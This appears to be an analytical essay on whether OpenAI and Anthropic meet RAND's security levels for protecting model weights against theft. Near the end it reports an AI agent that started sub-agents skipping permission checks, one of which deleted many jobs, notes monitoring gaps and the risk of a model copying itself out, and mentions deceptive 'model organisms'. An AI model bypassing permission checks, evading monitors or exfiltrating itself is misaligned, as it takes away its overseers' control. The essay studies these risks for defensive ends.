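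If RAND did make the reviews, it went further than in its 2024 report, which gave no lab a level. Its reviewers would also have known exactly what the levels mean, which removes one possible source of error. But without access to the labs, they would have had to rely on much the same kinds of evidence as other outsiders, perhaps with better contacts.

A reviewer in that position could hardly have established that a lab meets the whole SL3 benchmark. Suppose the reviewer could confirm 25 of the roughly 40 SL3 measures and was 95 per cent sure of each of the other 15. If those 15 are independent, the chance that the lab has all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. These numbers are invented and generous to the lab. An outside reviewer who rates a lab "at SL3" is therefore probably using the closest-match rule or the attacker rule.

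### How much does Anthropic's objection undermine?

Anthropic's objection is strongest for details that a company keeps private. Without access, reviewers would struggle to learn how many employees can copy the weights, or whether the security layers are independent of each other. Facts like these separate a lab at SL3 from one just below it, so the objection is a good reason not to read much into whether an assessment places Anthropic at SL3 or just below.

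It weakens the finding that Anthropic could not reliably stop a capable state much less, because Anthropic had written in August 2026 that its safeguards did not cover the most capable state attackers. Faisal also does not report that the company offered a different level. If Anthropic had thought it was at SL4, it would have had an obvious opportunity to say so, although it might have kept quiet to avoid describing its defences.

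Anthropic also decides who gets access to its systems. It isn't clear whether Anthropic refused RAND access or RAND never asked for it. The Jerusalem Post reports that on the day the Financial Times published its story, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. Kaplan was talking about the capabilities and safety measures of increasingly powerful models, not specifically about theft, but the same kind of access would address the company's complaint about the reviews.

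The objection concerns only Anthropic's rating. OpenAI had not replied to Reuters, and Faisal quotes no answer from it, so it is unclear whether the reviewers saw more of OpenAI's systems than of Anthropic's. If they saw just as little, the objection would weaken OpenAI's rating too, and that rating would be less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI has published less about its controls.

### Rosen and Neuberger

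Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, was firmer than the unnamed sources. Rosen told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which rules out the "at" in the sources' "at or just below". The word "fully" also suggests that Rosen had in mind a list of measures that the labs had partly completed. A strict reading of RAND's benchmarks would put such a lab at SL2. That sounds much worse than "just below SL3", but both can describe the same lab.

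Rosen has studied both companies' security practices, but it is unclear from the published accounts how, or whether Rosen had seen the reviews. If Rosen's judgment was based on the reviews, it adds no new evidence to the two sources' account. If it came from separate work, it is a second estimate from someone with relevant experience, and it supports the lower half of the reported range.

Rosen called SL3 well below what a lab needs against a highly capable state such as China. This follows from RAND's definitions, and a news story from the same day illustrates what such a state may be able to do. According to Reuters, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets them move quickly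 from one target to the next. China has denied such allegations in the past.

The suspected breaches are only indirect evidence about AI labs, but they are relevant to RAND's scale. If the CIA and the FBI, with their security budgets, cannot keep such hackers out of some of their networks, a fast-growing company will struggle to keep them out too. Automation also lets the same number of people make more attempts, so an OC3 team can probably do more damage with a tool like Artex than it could in 2024.

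Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about AI's risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. She told the newspaper that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She could be right whether they are at SL2 or SL3.

Others also want the government to take a larger role. According to Mehta, Rosen argued that the companies would benefit from the US government's classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A few days before the Financial Times story, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the leading labs' security as a national security responsibility and not as a business decision for the companies.

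Another reason for urgency emerged on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. According to Mehta, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A rival state would want such a method, especially if it has been collecting encrypted messages to read later. A high security level for weights would only partly protect the method. It would make it harder to steal a model that could find the method again, but a thief might also find a short document describing the method, and RAND's scale for weights does not cover such documents.

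### Which attackers did Anthropic leave out in August?

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An appendix deals with the security of model weights. The cybersecurity blog rud.is summarises it in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

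According to that summary, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as states that use novel chains of zero-days. Such a chain combines several unknown flaws, such as one to enter a network and another to take control of a server inside it. Faisal adds that Anthropic considered its security not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and said it was investing heavily to improve it.

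The table compares Anthropic's list with RAND's classes. Anthropic did not use those classes itself, so the matches are approximate.

| Attacker | Closest class on RAND's scale | Anthropic's position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | OC1 to OC3, depending on skill and money | In scope |
| Cybercriminal groups | Up to OC3 | In scope |
| Corporate spies | OC3 | In scope |
| Sophisticated insiders | OC3, or OC4 if a state trained and planted them | Out of scope |
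| States with novel zero-day chains | OC4 or OC5 | Out of scope |
| States using known flaws, phishing or stolen passwords | OC2 to OC4, depending on the size of the operation | Unclear |

Anthropic's aim covers most of the outside attackers in SL3 but leaves out at least some of the insiders. The number left out depends on whether the company kept its broad February definition of "sophisticated", which included anyone who could request access to the relevant systems. If it did, Anthropic was still below SL3 as an outcome in August. That fits Rosen's judgment and the lower half of the reported rating, and it comes from people who can see the internal systems.

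The exclusion also weakens Anthropic's claim that it can stop outsiders. Corporate spies are in scope, but one of their best options is to pay an employee, who may be out of scope.

Whether Anthropic can stop state attackers is less clear than headlines about the report suggest. Anthropic's exclusion, as rud.is and Faisal describe it, covers states that use novel zero-day chains. States can also send phishing emails, exploit a flaw that the lab has been slow to patch, or go through a supplier. Anthropic might stop some of these attacks, especially low-budget, low-priority ones. But a lab that doesn't promise to stop novel zero-day chains can hardly claim to be at SL4.

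### The controls behind the claim

The August appendix lists ten controls, many of which make a stolen password less useful. Staff use hardware security keys on authorised devices, privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and the cloud rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Together, these controls would greatly hinder a hacker who had tricked an employee into revealing login details.

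A dishonest employee would pass the same checks every working day. The listed controls that matter most against such a person are a second person's approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and central monitoring for unusual activity. The list includes more ways to keep outsiders out than to stop employees, which fits the scope Anthropic gave it.

rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six. This makes it harder to credit the company even with measures that seem to match RAND's list. Anthropic's allowlist of approved programs and its automated detection both matched SL3 requirements in the February report. If the six caveats fell at random among the ten controls, the chance that neither of those two carries one would be 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 per cent. A caveat may be trivial, such as a delay in covering newly bought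 laptops, or it may describe a way round the control. Only readers of the unredacted report can tell.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's report moderately reassuring overall, partly because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it did not have to. His judgment depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst. The same condition applies to the security appendix, since even believable admissions do not show that the list of weaknesses is complete.

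### What Anthropic wrote about other labs

Anthropic also wrote that no frontier AI developer currently meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains. This judgment covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as well as Anthropic itself, whereas the rating in the Financial Times covers only two companies.

However, the statement gives only a rough idea of the other labs' security levels. Meeting the bar requires stopping both insiders and a state, so a lab that could stop its own insiders but not a state would fail it and could still be at SL3. The statement is harder to reconcile with any lab being at SL4.

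Anthropic is also a much more reliable source on its own security than on its competitors'. Neither rud.is nor Faisal mentions any evidence for the claim about other labs. Anthropic's security staff probably hear a good deal from colleagues elsewhere in the industry, but they are unlikely to have inspected Google's data centres. The claim also makes the weakness Anthropic admits to look less like its own failure, since every lab would share it. The claim may still be true. No rival is known to have shown that it can stop such attackers, and Google, the company most often credited with strong infrastructure, claimed only SL2 for its Gemini models in 2025.

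### Why Anthropic expected the problem to get harder

The August report gives three reasons why protecting weights may become more difficult:

- Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them may become more sophisticated than a lab can reliably stop.
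- Theft becomes more attractive as labs close the easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

The third reason is that stealing the weights looks more attractive as the alternatives get harder. Someone who wants an AI model without its safeguards can try to use it under a false identity or train another model on its answers. Anthropic is making both harder by checking customers more closely and by hiding some of the reasoning text that makes answers useful for training.

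This may not have had much effect yet. Anthropic's newest defence against imitation replaces the text a model produces between its uses of tools with a shorter paraphrase. In August it applied only to Claude Fable 5. The company described its protections as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get round them, so a determined imitator still had an alternative to stealing weights.

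*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay in the Substack newsletter attacksurfaceai, gives a figure that supports the second reason. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. RAND's SL1 list allows two weeks for software updates. A lab that took the full two weeks would usually have been well ahead of attackers in 2022, but in 2026 it could be exposed for most of that time. Other layers of defence might still stop an attacker who got in this way.

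### "Broadly equivalent" to SL3

The same essay gives the most favourable rating of 2026, describing the security of frontier AI companies in general as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. A footnote adds that some of their measures are closer to SL4 and gives two examples from Anthropic's February report: the allowlist of programs and the limits on outgoing data. The footnote also says that OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

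Having two SL4-like measures does not show that a lab has everything on the SL3 list, and the essay gives no other basis for the level. The February report, which the essay cites, suggests a lower level for Anthropic at least, because it also contains the company's admission about sophisticated insiders.

The author also thinks that Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 demonstrate a "low baseline security posture", a description few people would give of a lab that fully met SL3. "Broadly" probably means that the author saw SL3 as the nearest level, without checking the labs against the benchmark. The essay doesn't rate the labs separately, and its examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it provides little evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

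### Models that the public never sees

The essay's main argument concerns which models a security level should cover. Labs use many models internally that they never release, and some are more dangerous than the public ones. They include:

- versions without safeguards, which researchers use to test what a model can do
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
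- models for internal work, such as automating AI research or monitoring other models
- versions with fewer restrictions on dual-use work, which some labs also give to vetted outsiders such as cyber defenders

The author proposes that labs keep an inventory of these models, assess what a thief could do with each, and protect the riskier ones against at least OC4 attackers. This would put those models at about SL4 while the rest of the company caught up. OpenAI's safety framework already includes part of this approach, requiring extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or that the company expects to reach, its "Critical" capability threshold. The author objects that a lab may never evaluate an internal variant built for a small research project, and so may never notice that the variant has crossed such a threshold.

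The same concern applies to the reviews. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the reviewers considered how the labs protect such models. If they looked mainly at the systems that serve customers, "at or just below SL3" may not describe the protection of the weights that a state would most want.

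Stolen weights can be more dangerous than the public version of the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic made Fable 5 more widely available because it had broader filters. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to invited organisations because of its hacking abilities.

Internal models are also a kind of insider that RAND's description of SL3, which mentions bribed or disgruntled employees, does not obviously cover. The essay warns that a model with access to a lab's systems might try to copy itself out. Anthropic's August report describes a milder incident, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number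 of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm it because it was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents.

Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs, and has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the checks from being skipped. In August, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of AI on sensitive clusters. Its main monitor examined 0.2 per cent of one broad category of internal traffic in which models use tools. These monitors look for misbehaviour by AI models, and Anthropic has separate controls on access to weights. But a human insider could direct an agent to copy the weights, and on a cluster with gaps like these, the company might again find out only from the consequences.

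## Did the labs' standing change between 2024 and 2026?

Published ratings of the leading labs rose a little. In February 2024 Ladish placed most labs between SL2 and SL3, and in December 2026 the Financial Times's sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic, at least, added many security measures between those dates. But the ratings are weak evidence of progress, because no analyst has published two ratings of the same lab using the same method.

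| Date described | Source | Labs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most labs | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| December 2024 | Dean | OpenAI, Anthropic | Level 2, on a stricter definition |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most frontier labs | Finishing SL2, moving to SL3 |
| August 2025 | Stein-Perlman | OpenAI | Slightly above SL2 |
| Mid-2026 | attacksurfaceai | Frontier labs in general | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 |
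| 2026, month unknown | Financial Times sources | OpenAI, Anthropic | At or just below SL3 |
| December 2026 | Rosen | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not fully at SL3 |

Some of the rise in the estimates may come from differences in wording. For example, a lab with every SL2 measure and 36 of the roughly 40 SL3 measures could be described as either "between SL2 and SL3" or "just below SL3".

The choice of labs also affects the comparison. Ladish and Thiergart were describing most labs, while the 2026 reviews covered two of the leading ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among the advanced labs that Thiergart thought might be starting on SL4, a reviewer who looked only at those two might have given a higher rating in 2025 too.

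Dean rated the same two companies as the 2026 reviewers, so that comparison is fairer. The companies appear to have risen by most of a level in two years, from level 2 to "at or just below SL3". However, Dean's definition was stricter than RAND's. And if RAND's list is read strictly, Rosen's judgment, as reported by Faisal, still places both companies at SL2, the level Dean gave them for 2024.

Anthropic's description of its own security is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. In 2025, and again in February and August 2026, the company did not include sophisticated insiders among the attackers it claimed to stop. By its own account, then, its SL3 protection had the same gap throughout. The gap may have narrowed if fewer employees could exploit it, but Anthropic has not published how many could.

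### What AI 2027 expected

In AI 2027, Dean forecast that the leading US labs would reach SL3 in 2026. That was about right if the two companies are at SL3. If Rosen is correct, they were still short of it in December, and even further short by Dean's stricter definition.

Dean was less accurate about the intermediate steps. He expected the labs to wait until 2026 to restrict outgoing data, but Anthropic already had preliminary limits in May 2025. Insider threats have remained a problem for longer.

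In the forecast, China does not steal the weights until early 2027. Dean expected the lab to respond by moving to level 4, and thought a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5.

### Why the ratings rose

The labs may have added measures without finishing the SL3 list. This is the best-supported explanation, at least for Anthropic, which reported more than 100 new controls in 2025. It is also consistent with Rosen's use of "fully". OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to tell when or how much its security improved.

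Alternatively, the labs' security may have hardly changed, and later assessors may have had more information about it. Anthropic published three accounts of its weight security between May 2025 and August 2026. An outsider who gives credit only for disclosed controls will raise a lab's rating whenever the lab discloses more. But if disclosure were the main cause of the change in ratings, Anthropic should have been rated higher than OpenAI, and the reviews gave both companies the same rating. This is a weak test, since the reviewers may have had private sources on OpenAI, and "at or just below" is broad enough to include two labs with different levels of security.

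The labs may also have improved while attackers improved about as fast. For analysts who judge a lab by the attackers it would stop, this could explain why the rise was so small, though not why there was a rise at all. The evidence on attackers' progress is much better because it comes from thousands of organisations, not only a few secretive labs.

### How a lab can gain measures and become less safe

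RAND's lists date from 2024, so a lab can meet more of the SL3 list and still become more likely to have its weights stolen if attackers improve faster than it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab faces ten independent attempts a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of success. Its yearly risk is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent. The lab then adds measures that halve the chance to 2 per cent, but AI lets the attackers make 30 attempts. The risk is now 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent, yet an auditor who counted the lab's measures would report progress. In practice the risk might rise less, or fall, because attackers who share a tool tend to fail for the same reasons.

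There is good evidence that attackers now get more from the same resources. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described operations that misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its cases include:

- a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw against at least four websites, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for political campaigns
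- affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours
- a Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month

The last case bears on RAND's lists, which call for more independent security layers at SL4 than at SL3 because a state may hold many zero-days at once. If a small group can build up its own stock, the same reasoning begins to apply to non-state attackers. The case is suggestive at most, since it involved only "possible" zero-days in network equipment in general.

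AI does little to help small groups plant trained agents, intercept communications or protect their hackers from arrest, as states can. It also does little to make researchers easier to bribe. AI therefore weakens SL3's protection against hacking faster than its protection against insiders, which is the part of SL3 that Anthropic says it lacks.

According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing access keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes without success.

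That is better evidence in the labs' favour than the absence of a known theft. But it involves only one group, and having access to a model is not the same as having a copy of its weights. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it can report only the attempts it noticed.

In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A review of a lab's security from the summer of 2026 would therefore have been based on a milder threat than the lab faced by the time the Financial Times reported this rise.

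Defenders also have AI. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That should be less true of AI labs than of most organisations, because the labs have the best models and the staff to use them.

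### Does good practice still work?

The NCSC said in its November warning that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin explains that the agency meant AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. CyberScoop reported that the agency judged good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion. In *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, Riley (2026) notes that stolen credentials and unpatched devices appear throughout these cases. Riley also says that no intrusion relied on a novel technique, which is slightly too strong given the WordPress flaw in the hacktivist's case.

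Other specialists think the alarm is overdone. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, says companies can monitor AI agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some capability and speed. Hartman and the others were mainly responding to fears that AI systems would run out of control, not assessing how labs store weights, but many of the same controls apply.

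This reply is convincing for SL2. Using hardware security keys and installing security patches promptly are ordinary good practice, and they block the methods that most of these attackers used. A lab that implements SL2 thoroughly is probably still protected against OC2 attackers.

Stopping nearly all attacks is a good result for a company that can recover from a breach, but it is less reassuring for SL3 because a lab cannot recall stolen weights. A group that wants a particular model also has a reason to keep trying when an opportunist would move on to an easier target.

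The reply also depends on the models attackers currently use. The NCSC blamed the autumn's attacks largely on freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK's AI Security Institute has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours.

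### What keeps labs below SL4

Thiergart said in 2025 that only SL5 requires coordination across industry and government, which implies that a lab could reach SL4 largely by itself. The obstacles are mainly cost, time and motivation.

Much of the burden is lost productivity. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider-threat programmes would be prohibitive for AI labs, because researchers need to share work to keep pace with competitors. US security clearances are too slow for the industry, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Thiergart was discussing SL5, but SL4's vetting and physically separate storage cause milder versions of the same problems.

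RAND considered confidential computing for AI chips immature in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the host computer's main processor. Commercial designs also aren't meant to stop physical attacks, and they have no way to stop someone from stealing data by combining operations that are each permitted. These features take time because the manufacturer has to design them into the chip, and a lab cannot add them later.

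These gaps are relative to SL5, and SL4 demands less. But *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, treats hardware-enforced protection of weights as still to be developed and ranks stopping the most capable attackers among the field's hardest problems.

The commercial incentive is weak because a lab pays the whole cost of better security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined how the US enforces security in industries with similar problems. It covered seven compliance regimes, including ones for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The bodies that created the seven regimes had concluded that market forces alone would not produce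 adequate safeguards.

Mitch and colleagues then rated four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
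| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first is rated as defending against states. It would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce that could inspect labs, have government teams try to break in, and suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. Thiergart suggested a milder approach, in which labs that reach a given level would get cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

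The ratings are the researchers' judgments about regimes that did not exist for AI, so they are not evidence of what a law would achieve. If these judgments are right, labs left to regulate themselves will tend to stop at the level of security that their customers and their own policies require. The 2026 ratings fit that prediction, but they may also simply reflect how little time labs have had, since RAND published its lists only in May 2024 and some of the measures take years.

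### How far away is SL5?

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives the most concrete idea of how much labs still have to do. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI labs in ten areas, from access control to supply chains. It covers only measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as new buildings and chips, and leaves many other measures for later versions.

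Under the draft, a lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit there in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would make it impossible to send the weights out even if every other defence failed, and larger transfers would use encrypted storage devices. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before running in an enclave, so nobody could write and run code there interactively.

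Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because such training requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. They speculate that sites could instead synchronise once a day using storage devices carried between them.

The physical and personnel rules resemble those for classified government work. Rooms must block electromagnetic leaks, and the racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that cuts the power of stray signals by a factor of ten billion. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

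Even so, the draft is looser than RAND's SL3 list on how often labs should rescreen their most trusted staff, which it sets at every 13 months rather than every six. Thiergart and colleagues rely on intensive monitoring between screenings, which may well catch more than more frequent screening would, but a lab that followed their draft exactly would still not meet this SL3 requirement.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. More money alone will not settle these questions, so getting from SL3 to SL5 is partly a research problem.

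The target is to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they would still have to switch it on. That may be too late for the models that need it most. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force thinks labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if they stay on the default path.
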